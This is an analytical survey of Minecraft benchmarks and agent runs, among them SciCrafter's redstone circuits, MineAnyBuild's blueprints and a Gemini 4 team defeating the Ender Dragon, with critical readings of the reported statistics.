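BASALT is a research contest, first held in 2021, in which people judge tasks that a program cannot easily score. Its four tasks are finding a cave, making a waterfall, building a pen for village animals and building a house that suits the village around it. Agents see only the screen. Judges watch two recordings of the same task and choose the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill uses these choices to rank the agents and estimates how uncertain each agent's position is.

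A ranking shows which agent did better, but the top-ranked agent may still have built a poor house. The organizers' set of more than 3,000 comparisons includes recordings of human players, so an agent's rating at least shows how far it is from a human player's.

The contest's training data includes examples of house building. The organizers released nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the four tasks, with the player's action recorded for each of about 26 million images. An agent trained on them has many houses to copy, but it still has to fit one into a village it has not seen.

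Voyager had a more basic problem, which was that GPT-4 worked from text alone and could not see flaws in its own buildings. Wang and colleagues therefore had people help. A person either looked at the structure and described what was wrong, so that GPT-4 could revise its program, or divided the building into smaller steps and assigned them in order. With this help, Voyager built a Nether portal and a house.

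The portal is a rectangular frame of obsidian, so it requires almost no design. A house requires more, but a person either criticized the work or set the order of the steps. The demonstrations show that GPT-4 could write programs that put blocks where someone wanted them. Like STEVE-1's towers, they are weak evidence that the agent could have planned the structure alone.

### Imagining a building before placing blocks

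Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Creative Agents*, tried to do without the person by dividing the agent in two. An imaginator turns the description into a detailed design, and a controller builds it. In their notation, the probability that the agent takes action *a* is

*P*(*a* | *s*, *l*) = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *I*(*g* | *l*) × *π*(*a* | *s*, *g*, *l*)

where *l* is the instruction, *s* is the state of the game and *g* is an imagined result. The imaginator *I* determines how likely each design is, and the controller *π* determines what to do given one of them. "Build a house" fits countless designs, so a controller that has only those words must settle the design and the next action together. Once the imaginator has produced one particular house, the controller only has to build that house.

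The researchers compared three agents of this kind with GPT-4 on its own. GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

| Agent | How it forms a design | How it builds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | No separate step | GPT-4 writes Mineflayer code |
| Written design | GPT-4 answers five questions about materials, size and main features | GPT-4 writes Mineflayer code |
| Picture and code | An image generator draws the building | GPT-4V writes Mineflayer code from the picture |
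| Picture and imitation | An image generator draws the building | One network converts the picture into a 3D grid of blocks, and another, trained by behavior cloning, places them |

The image generator was Stable Diffusion, an open model that Zhang and colleagues trained further on captioned pictures of Minecraft buildings.

Each of the 20 test instructions combines a randomly chosen type of building with several features. Examples include a sandstone pyramid, a tower made mainly of leaves, an obsidian fortress and an ice volcano. Using screenshots of the results, GPT-4V and 49 people chose the better of two buildings and scored each building on four criteria: whether it matched the instruction, how complex it was, how good it looked, and whether it had necessary parts such as windows and entrances.

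People and GPT-4V both gave the highest average scores to the agent that wrote code from a picture, followed by the one that wrote code from a written design. GPT-4V gave the lowest scores to GPT-4 working without a separate design step, while people gave the lowest scores to the imitation-trained builder. The design step therefore seems to have helped GPT-4. But by the human scores, having a picture of the building did not help the imitation-trained builder, which could not reproduce it.

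Comparing four agents on 20 tasks gives 120 pairs of buildings, and GPT-4V chose the same winner as the majority of people in 75 of them (62.5%). Chance agreement would be about 50%. If the pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the agreement would run from about 54% to 71%. On the four separate criteria, agreement ranged from 52% to 71%. These results are too weak to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a model can reliably stand in for human judges.

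A judge this unreliable can still help rank agents over many buildings, because some of its errors cancel out. GPT-4V also judged buildings it had helped make, but people agreed with it about the top two agents, so favoritism probably does not explain those agents' lead.

The buildings were simple, and many of their flaws came from the controllers. GPT-4 tended to write loops that each produced a flat wall, so its buildings came out square. The pictures showed only the outside of a building, and GPT-4V sometimes responded with a solid block with no rooms. Mineflayer's path-finding broke through blocks whenever the agent had no clear route, which left holes in finished walls. The imitation-trained builder could not place some of the blocks in its grids because they floated in the air.

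None of the four criteria measures originality. An ice volcano is probably rarer in the training data than a sandstone pyramid, but the shape of a volcano and the appearance of ice are both familiar, so building a good one would show at most that an agent can combine familiar elements. To show that a design was new, researchers would have to compare it with the most similar buildings the models had trained on.

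Zhang and colleagues describe their agents as the first to create diverse buildings in survival mode. They chose this mode because the agent has to walk and climb to place its blocks, which makes construction more realistic. They scored only the finished building, so the scores are not evidence that an agent could have gathered the materials it needed.

### From a description to a blueprint

Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MineAnyBuild*, tested design without asking the model to build anything itself. The model writes a blueprint, a grid that specifies the block in each position, and Mineflayer constructs it automatically. Their benchmark has about 4,000 tasks of five types:

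- **Plan generation:** The model writes a blueprint from a description with some explanation. For an apple, the instructions suggest making the stem from black terracotta.
- **Spatial understanding:** The instructions list the position of every block, layer by layer, and the model converts the list into a blueprint.
- **Creativity:** The model receives a looser instruction and has to come up with an imaginative design.
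- **Spatial reasoning:** The model looks at pictures of block shapes and decides which ones are the same shape turned around.
- **Spatial commonsense:** The model answers questions about everyday layouts, such as whether a refrigerator belongs in a bathroom.

GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, scored the plans, the creative designs and the commonsense answers. The table shows results for six of the 13 models. Spatial reasoning scores are percentages, and the other task scores are out of 10. The last column, which is not in the paper, averages the scores for the three tasks that produce a blueprint.

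| Model | Plan generation | Spatial understanding | Creativity | Spatial reasoning | Commonsense | Overall, out of 100 | Blueprint average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.27 | 4.75 | 2.73 | 24.4% | 7.32 | 41.02 | 3.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.48 | 5.07 | 3.10 | 17.6% | 6.94 | 40.70 | 3.88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.53 | 4.80 | 2.73 | 16.9% | 7.52 | 40.54 | 3.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.21 | 4.63 | 3.24 | 19.8% | 6.90 | 39.92 | 3.69 |
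| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 16.0% | 6.30 | 23.30 | 1.25 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 19.8% | 4.94 | 15.56 | 0.29 |

The overall score gives each type of task equal weight, so two-fifths of it comes from questions about pictures. This makes it a poor measure of building ability. GPT-4o has the highest overall score but only the fourth-highest blueprint average. InternVL2.5-2B, a small open model, gets nearly two-thirds of its overall score from commonsense questions and produces almost no usable blueprints.

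Its two kinds of score show that a model can be much worse at building a structure than at discussing one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 6.30 on commonsense but only 1.29 on plan generation. The comparison is rough because the scores measure different things, and a model may also lose points for formatting the grid badly even if its design is reasonable.

Spatial understanding requires no invention, because the instructions already contain the whole design. Even so, the best model scored only 5.07 out of 10 for converting the design from one format to another. Trouble keeping track of coordinates therefore probably causes some of the failures in plan generation too, so a low score for a castle is weak evidence that the model could not design one.

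Only two of the 13 models scored above 25% on spatial reasoning, and the highest score was 26.7%. Guessing would get at least 25% right, since some questions have four options and others only two. Small models did about as well as large ones. If spatial reasoning mattered much for writing blueprints, the two sets of scores would probably rise together, but GPT-4o mini had the best spatial reasoning score and the lowest blueprint average of the seven proprietary models.

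Wei and colleagues took their designs from the internet. They started with about 7,000 buildings from sites where players share their work and about 500 pieces of interior decoration, and kept more than 500 designs in total. A model could have trained on descriptions or pictures of the same buildings, but its low scores show that any such training did not help much. The creativity scores are also a weak measure of novelty, because they depend on a model's judgment.

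These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show what the newest models can do. The results still help separate weakness in designing a structure from weakness in writing the design down.

### Circuits that have to work

Whether a machine works is easier to test than whether a building is good, which can depend on many things. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore used machines to give an open-ended construction task an objective test. In their benchmark, SciCrafter, agents must build redstone circuits that light a set of lamps in a required pattern when someone presses a button. Many different circuits can pass, and a program checks the lamps 20 times a second. Zheng and colleagues had dropped such machines, among other tasks, from MineDojo's creative list.

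There are five kinds of circuit. The agent has to:

- light all the lamps together
- light them together using a main line with branches
- light them in order, with set delays between them
- light lamps at different distances at the same moment
- keep all the lamps lit for a set time

Each kind has five levels, with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 lamps, for a total of 25 tasks.

A circuit that works for four lamps may not work for 32, because the signal has to travel farther. Redstone dust carries a signal with a strength of up to 15, which falls by one with every block, so the signal dies out after 15 blocks. A repeater restores it to full strength, but it passes the signal in only one direction and adds a delay, so distant lamps light later than near ones. To fix this, the agent has to put repeaters on the short routes as well, only to delay the signal. This calls for means-end reasoning, because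 the agent has to use a familiar part for a different purpose.

The agents were language models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which let them use tools and keep notes. They worked in creative mode, which supplies unlimited blocks, and could place any block anywhere with a single command. They could press the button and observe the result up to 50 times per task. The game showed which blocks changed but not whether the circuit had passed, so the agents had to work that out themselves.

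### SciCrafter's scores and the effect of help

Every model attempted each task eight times, or 200 attempts in all, starting with the smallest circuits and carrying its experience forward. Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. One was a hint that named the missing knowledge in a few words, such as "Signal-Strength-Decay". The other was a second agent, called the scientist, which ran controlled experiments when the main agent asked it a question and recorded the findings in a shared notebook. The table shows success rates in percent.

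| Model | No help | Hints | Scientist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0 | 52.5 | 35.0 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 51.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23.0 | 45.5 | 33.5 | 53.0 |
| Grok 4 | 22.5 | 42.5 | 33.5 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.5 | 42.5 | 25.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.0 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 46.5 |

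The top five scores without help are too close to rank, since a difference of five points over 200 attempts could easily be due to chance. Newer models have since finished the full game, so 26% is not a current limit.

Hints helped more than the scientist did for every model except Qwen2.5-72B. Zhou and colleagues use the effect of hints to measure how often an agent failed to recognize what it needed to find out. They conclude that this failure is becoming a major obstacle for the strongest models. But Qwen3-32B, the weakest model without help, gained 27.0 points from hints, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 26.5. The share of failures that remain even with both kinds of help shrinks as models improve.

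Some of the hints also came close to giving the answer. "Nested-Hub-Fanout" names the layout that the eight-lamp circuit needs, in which a central hub feeds several smaller ones. "Strong-Power-Support-Block" indicates that the button should power the block it is attached to. A model that had learned about redstone from the web could have recognized such a phrase and recalled the rest of the design. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their hints may have had more than one effect.

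The scientist's contribution is just as hard to interpret. The scientist had a basic Minecraft wiki as well as instructions for running experiments, so some of its gains may have come from reading the wiki. The researchers also tried different notebook formats and describe the format as critical. With both kinds of help, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 64.0% of the time (128 successes) when each finding had to include evidence, limits and an example, compared with 58.0% (116 successes) when it wrote its own summary. A 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +16 percentage points.

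### Where the circuits failed

Gemini 3 Pro's results by level show how success fell as the circuits grew.

| Number of lamps | No help | Hints | Hints and scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 32.5% | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| 16 | 27.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| 32 | 12.5% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Zhou and colleagues write that the model without help failed completely at 32 lamps, but their scores show it succeeded in 5 of 40 attempts.

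The success rate can fall on larger circuits even if the agent knows how to build them, because there are more chances for a mistake. If an agent with both kinds of help wired about 2% of lamps incorrectly, and each mistake was independent, it would complete 92.5% of circuits with four lamps and 54% of those with 32, very close to the actual results. It would also complete about 29% of circuits with 64 lamps, or 11 or 12 out of 40. The agent completed none, so something else must have stopped it at that size. It may have lost track of the layout or failed to work out how to use repeaters at that scale. It may also have run out of space, since the build area is the same size at every level. A working circuit built by a person under the same rules would show that the largest tasks were possible.

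In one failed circuit with 32 lamps, the agent installed repeaters backward, which cut off 24 of the lamps. Other circuits had long lines of redstone dust with nothing to strengthen the signal. The hardest faults to notice were in how the dust connected. Dust does not carry a signal diagonally, and it joins automatically to any dust beside it, so a circuit can look correct and still be broken. An agent that knew the rules could still install a repeater backward by writing one wrong direction, much as the models tested in MineAnyBuild had trouble with coordinates they had been given.

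Without help, Gemini 3 Pro did worst at lighting lamps in order, succeeding 12.5% of the time, compared with 20.0% to 37.5% for the other kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the hardest kind under all conditions, but with hints the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time, more often than the 42.5% for branching circuits. The program allowed a timing error of one tick (a twentieth of a second) in delays of one or two ticks, so by the published formula, two lamps that lit together would pass even if they were meant to light one tick apart.

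### Whether the circuits were new to the agents

Zhou and colleagues intended SciCrafter to force agents to discover how redstone works, but they used the game's normal rules, which players have documented in great detail. They plan to vary the rules in future versions, which would make recall less useful, as *Mars* did by altering recipes. For now, an agent that builds a successful circuit could have remembered the design, adapted one it knew or worked it out through experiments.

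There is some evidence that agents can apply experience from smaller circuits to larger ones. Gemini 3 Pro completed 7.5% of 16-lamp circuits when it started every task afresh, and 27.5% when it had first worked on smaller circuits. We would expect this if it reused what it had learned about wiring. However, its success rate on four-lamp circuits was also higher in the second experiment, at 57.5% compared with 37.5%. These circuits came first, so it should have had no earlier experience to draw on, and some of the apparent benefit is probably due to chance. Other models gained less, and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with experience.

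SciCrafter's main contribution is to show that an open-ended task can be judged without relying on anyone's taste. The agents usually failed a clear test, so the gap is in their ability, not in how it was measured. They may not fail as often at building a haunted house, where a misplaced block rarely ruins the result.

### The abilities each test leaves out

Comparing these results requires knowing which part of the work the agent actually did.

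| Test | Inventing a design | Placing blocks accurately | Obtaining materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASALT's house task | Some, since the house must suit the village | Yes, with keyboard and mouse controls | No, the agent starts with building materials |
| Voyager's house and portal | Some, with a person's criticism or breakdown | Through program commands | Not measured |
| Creative Agents | Yes | Partly, with help from path-finding software | Not measured |
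| MineAnyBuild | Yes, except in spatial understanding | No, Mineflayer builds from the blueprint | No |
| SciCrafter | Yes, for a required function | No, one command sets each block | No |

An agent can be good at designing a structure and poor at placing its blocks, or the reverse. GROOT could place the blocks of a snow golem itself, but it took the design from a video. A language model in SciCrafter has to decide where every block goes, but it never has to aim at one. Neither result would predict how well an agent could design a house and then place the blocks itself.

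Obtaining materials gets the least attention, although it can be most of the work. One of Zhang and colleagues' instructions asks for a silver Egyptian pyramid made of iron blocks. A small solid pyramid with five square layers, nine, seven, five, three and one blocks across, takes 165 blocks. Each block takes nine iron ingots, so the pyramid needs 1,485 ingots, compared with three for an iron pickaxe.

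In survival play, the mining required would affect the design. The same pyramid takes only 81 blocks, or 729 ingots, if the builder leaves it hollow, and it looks identical from outside. An agent that planned back from the finished pyramid to the mining would have a strong reason to build it hollow or make it smaller. When a benchmark supplies the blocks, a solid pyramid requires no extra mining, so the agent's choice of design doesn't show whether it considered the work needed to build it.

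## Gemini 4 and GPT-6: general-purpose models playing the full game

In October 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon had finished Minecraft by killing the Ender Dragon. A month earlier, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached the late game before an explosion destroyed its equipment. Neither company built its model for Minecraft, but both models got well past collecting diamonds, the point where training for VPT and Dreamer 4 stopped. The Gemini agents wrote their own programs and found ways around many setbacks, but countless guides describe the overall route to the dragon. Other models did much worse on two 2026 benchmarks, one that hides where things are and one that hides which steps have to come first.

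### The run that killed the dragon

Researchers had long treated killing the dragon as a distant goal. Scientific American covered an earlier version of Dreamer that took about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond. In that article, Jeff Clune, one of VPT's developers, called killing the dragon an even bigger target for AI.

The agents in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* had very little help. Each controlled a player in a randomly generated survival world on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage than usual and hunger cannot kill. The researchers told them in a single paragraph to defeat the dragon by any means within the rules and to decide among themselves how to share the work. The agents' other instructions applied to any task, such as to check the result of each action and record lessons in a shared memory. The researchers assigned no roles and did not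 intervene during the run.

Like Voyager, the agents used API control, writing JavaScript programs and reading the returned text. But they had only the standard Mineflayer library and its path-finding plugin, with no added system for choosing tasks and no skill library. They wrote 2,783 programs in 27 hours and 14 minutes, 22% of which ended in an error. The players died 605 times, mostly to monsters.

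| Milestone | Time (hours:minutes) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0:06 | Mine iron ore |
| Iron tools | 0:14 | Mine diamonds |
| Flint and steel | 1:04 | Light the Nether portal |
| Nether portal | 1:42 | Enter the Nether |
| Nether fortress | 2:57 | Find blazes |
| Ender pearls | 3:06 | Half of the recipe for an Eye of Ender |
| Blaze rods | 4:17 | Source of blaze powder, the other half |
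| Eyes of Ender | 10:43 | Locate the stronghold and open its portal |
| Stronghold | 13:17 | Reach the portal to the End |
| The End | 13:33 | Fight the dragon |
| All ten crystals destroyed | 26:34 | Stop the dragon from healing |
| Ender Dragon killed | 27:14 | |

The team started with no items and obtained diamonds in under two hours. Most earlier tests cover this part of the game. Getting blaze powder out of the Nether then took more than six hours. One agent burned to death carrying twelve pieces of the powder, and a fireball destroyed a pile of dropped items. The fight in the End lasted nearly 14 hours, about half of the run.

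Ten minutes in, an agent named janesick proposed roles in the game's chat, and within a minute another, auratian, answered with a different plan. A third, gyldenia, went to look for food, flint and beds. Nobody had told the agents to get beds, which aren't needed to obtain diamonds. A bed helps in a dragon hunt because players who die come back to life beside it. The agents may have found beds in the village rather than crafted them, so this is evidence about choosing an intermediate goal more than about crafting.

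### Locating the stronghold and reaching the crystals

The portal to the End lies in an underground stronghold, which can be more than a kilometer away. A thrown Eye of Ender flies toward the nearest one, but a single throw gives only a direction. janesick therefore threw two eyes from different places. Its program recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds, worked out the direction of flight and calculated where the two lines cross by solving

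*P*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> = *P*<sub>2</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>

Here *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are the starting points on the map, *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are the directions, and *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> are the distances to the crossing. The first line started at (17.5, −164.5) and ran 0.324 blocks east and 0.946 blocks north for every block of its length. After about 1,280 blocks, it met the second line at (432, −1376). The portal room was at (463, −1406), 43 blocks from the estimate.

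The dragon was much harder for the team and killed its players 69 times. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state through Mineflayer and wrote down rules, such as approaching only when it perches. When the dragon got stuck, all four players jumped into the void within six minutes of each other to empty the End, so that it would unload and the dragon would reset.

About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that ten crystals on top of obsidian pillars kept healing the dragon to full health. It also worked out that a player without a pickaxe could reach a crystal by stacking dirt beside the pillar and climbing up, then punch the crystal and dig back down by hand. The team destroyed all ten in four hours and 40 minutes. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal was destroyed. The player who struck the final blow had 2.5 of 20 health points left.

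The agents' actions are a clear case of means-end reasoning. To kill the dragon they had to stop it from healing, which meant reaching the crystals, which they could do with dirt. But triangulating with two eyes and climbing stacked blocks are familiar techniques among players, and ordinary guides to the fight explain the crystals. Gemini had almost certainly learned about the crystals in training, yet the team fought in the End for about seven hours before an agent acted on that knowledge. The agents seem to have been better at solving a problem they had identified than at recalling the relevant fact when they needed it.

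### A known route and newly written programs

The intermediate goals, from iron tools to the crystals, are the same in every world, but the actions needed to achieve each one depend on where the player is and what it is carrying. The researchers acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. They describe the run as a test of whether an agent can turn that knowledge into working programs over a day-long task. The agents could also use web search, though none of their game programs connected to the internet and they never mentioned a search in their chat.

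The evidence on the means is strong. The agents wrote 42 helper functions and kept them running between programs, including one that keeps a player afloat in water. Nineteen minutes in, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting and explained how to avoid it. A function with the fix appears in 655 programs by all four agents. Later, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender. Two agents told the fourth, bulicame, exactly where the eyes were and when they would disappear, and bulicame collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

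No guide covers that situation, and a memorized routine would not have kept working through hundreds of deaths at unpredictable points. The agents kept choosing their next steps based on what had just gone wrong. This is much better evidence of flexible behavior than Voyager's success on tasks that add only a few steps to the path to iron tools.

The run is much weaker evidence that the agents could have worked out the route without already knowing it. A player who had never heard of the dragon would have to discover that blaze powder and an ender pearl combine into an eye, that the eye points to a stronghold, and that twelve eyes open a portal. Gemini could recall all of this. Crafting an obscure item with a documented recipe would be much the same kind of task, because the agents could look up or remember the steps and then write programs for them.

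Gemini's dragon kill is also a single run. It was the first launch the researchers tried, so they did not pick the best of many attempts, but one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). The paper mentions two other dragon kills, both from community projects. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent won on Normal difficulty using 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The other paired a planner with a model that selects actions, and played a known speedrun world on Peaceful difficulty. Both projects had tools or conditions that the Gemini run did not.

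The agents were slow compared with skilled players, whose record for a random world is under seven minutes. The median time people report for finishing the game is 45 hours. The four players spent 27 hours each, or about 109 player-hours in total, but programs were running for only about 40% of that time (44 player-hours). At Gemini's introductory prices, the run up to the win cost about $520.

### GPT-6 Astra loses its equipment

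GPT-6 Astra instead attempted the game through ordinary computer use, a form of low-level control. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, had it play for 141 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes it as a general model for computer use, software engineering, science and professional work. SIMA 2 had also played with keyboard and mouse controls, but its named successes in Minecraft involved only basic materials and common monsters.

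Astra got much further. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, Astra had collected valuable items for the end of the game and put them in a chest. Then a creeper, a monster that explodes near players, blew up the chest and Astra's bed, so Astra lost the items and the place where it would return after dying. It later discovered the loss, and Vals AI wrote that everything "went downhill from here". Astra spent several hours just farming potatoes.

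A player with nothing needs food, so some farming was sensible, but several hours of it would fit an agent that had lost track of its larger goal and kept repeating the current task. This is a plainer explanation than the humanlike loss of motivation that Tom's Hardware describes. Astra had already obtained the items once, so rebuilding did not require a new plan. Its weakness was more likely in recovering from a setback than in knowing the steps.

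The Gemini team also lost important items many times, but each player had three teammates to help with recovery and shared notes on what to do next. Astra had no teammates, and it had stored its valuables where one explosion could destroy them along with its bed. These two runs can't establish which model plans better because they used different controls and numbers of players.

Vals AI wrote that Astra had gone further than any previous AI system. This is probably true of play through ordinary computer use, but the claim soon became too broad because the Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon on September 15, the day before the article appeared. "End-game items" is also a loose measure of progress. Even so, Astra's run is impressive for low-level control, since earlier agents in these cases all struggled with much shorter tasks.

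### EviCraft: searching without seeing through rock

Like Voyager, the Gemini agents could use Mineflayer to locate ore behind solid rock. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, measured how much this matters. They ran the same agents in the same worlds under two conditions:

- **Line of sight:** The agent and its tools know only about blocks and creatures that have been visible from the player's position or that the player has touched. They forget a block after 20 seconds out of view.
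- **Hidden blocks included:** The agent and its tools know about everything in the nearby part of the world, as with standard Mineflayer tools.

The line-of-sight condition is still generous. The agent sees in every direction at once, even in the dark, and always identifies blocks correctly.

In the Survival task, agents start with nothing and have an hour of game time to work toward opening the End portal. The clock stops during model inference. The score is the value of the furthest milestone reached, from 10 for the most basic resources to 300 for the portal. The Discovery task gives agents two hours to collect as many different items as they can. Each score is an average over 50 runs.

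| Model | Survival, line of sight | Survival, hidden blocks | Discovery, line of sight | Discovery, hidden blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 | 136.8 | 171.9 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 | 118.7 | 132.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 | 93.8 | 113.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 | 69.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 | 54.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 18.8 |

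When their tools could detect only blocks in line of sight, the three Flash models made an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of runs but found a diamond in just 32% to 40%. When the tools could also detect blocks hidden behind rock, the models found a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs. Kimi, the strongest model tested, found diamonds in 72% of its line-of-sight runs but never reached the Nether in them. It reached the Nether in 52% of runs when its tools could detect hidden blocks.

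Yi and colleagues traced the gap to the search for hidden targets. They had DeepSeek attempt each stage separately, starting with everything it needed from earlier stages. On stages with nothing hidden to find, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts when limited to line of sight and 149 of 150 when it could see hidden blocks. On stages that required finding iron, diamonds, obsidian, a fortress or the End portal, the figures were 41 and 125. Letting DeepSeek see through obstacles while keeping the other limits closed 93% of the gap between its two Survival scores.

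The agents' instructions gave the depths at which ores generate and recommended digging parallel tunnels to find diamonds, so the agents did not fail for lack of a published method. People who received the same information and used the same commands found a diamond in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 for DeepSeek. The agents therefore still faced a hard practical problem even when they knew the route and a good general method. Standard tools largely solve that problem for them.

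Yi and colleagues did not test Gemini 4, so it is unclear how much worse its team would do if limited to line of sight. The extra information from Mineflayer probably helped with early steps such as finding diamonds. It helped less with finding the stronghold, which was 1.3 kilometers from the village, because Mineflayer only covers the area near a player. The agents had to locate the stronghold by triangulation, as people do.

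The Discovery scores are more informative about crafting. In five of the models, excluding the smallest, access to hidden blocks raised the number of items that depend on ores, deep rock or the other dimensions by 27% to 93%. For items made from surface materials, the change ranged from −5% to +20%. The agents could therefore craft a wide range of items without seeing through rock, although they chose the targets themselves and most recipes are easy to find in guides.

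### MineExplorer: prerequisites the instruction leaves out

In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to make remembered guides less useful. They started with 3,382 atomic tasks from Minecraft Universe and used Claude Opus 4.6 to remove those that depend on rules peculiar to Minecraft. The remaining 1,497 rely mostly on common sense. A team of AI agents combined up to four of these tasks into one problem, built a scene for it and wrote an instruction that leaves some steps unstated. For example, a tested agent told to mine a block might first have to prepare a tool. People checked the results and kept 813 problems.

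The models work from images of the game and have three minutes for each problem. A program checks whether they complete each step. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, grouped by the number of tasks in a problem.

| Model | One task | Two tasks | Three tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7 | 32.7 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.2 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 8.4 |
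| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6 | 20.1 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8 | 12.2 | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 2.6 |

Some decline is inevitable as problems combine more tasks, as with SciCrafter's larger circuits. If Claude Opus 4.6 had completed every step as reliably as it did single tasks, it would have solved about 60% of two-task problems and 36% of four-task ones. Its actual scores were far lower. It completed between 53% and 57% of the steps, whether a problem had two, three or four. If it completed each step independently at those rates, it would solve about 32% of two-step problems, 17% of three-step ones and 8% of four-step ones, which is close to its actual scores or a little below them. Combining two tasks therefore makes each step harder, but adding more tasks hardly increases that difficulty.

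Hidden prerequisites may not be the main reason. Ju and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6's failed steps and found that the most common cause was getting lost or not reaching the target, while mistaking the goal accounted for only about 10%. They did not test instructions that list every step, which would show how much the omissions matter. Extra time would probably not have helped much, since the model used an average of 107 of the 1,800 available steps on the multi-task problems it solved.

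### Success without a published route

Neither benchmark shows whether the newest models could finish a long Minecraft task that no guide describes. EviCraft requires finding diamonds in unknown locations, but by a known method. MineExplorer comes closer because no guide covers its particular combinations of tasks, but their prerequisites are common sense, and the models it tested came out before Gemini 4 and GPT-6. The best of those models solved only 23.9% of the problems with more than one task.

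The most direct evidence on a newer model comes from outside Minecraft. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games in which the player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and used them to plan. Remembered walkthroughs are a poor explanation for this, so Astra can evidently discover a route it wasn't given, at least in small, turn-based worlds. Minecraft also requires the player to search, aim and survive attacks, and in Vals AI's test a creeper stopped Astra on a route it already knew.
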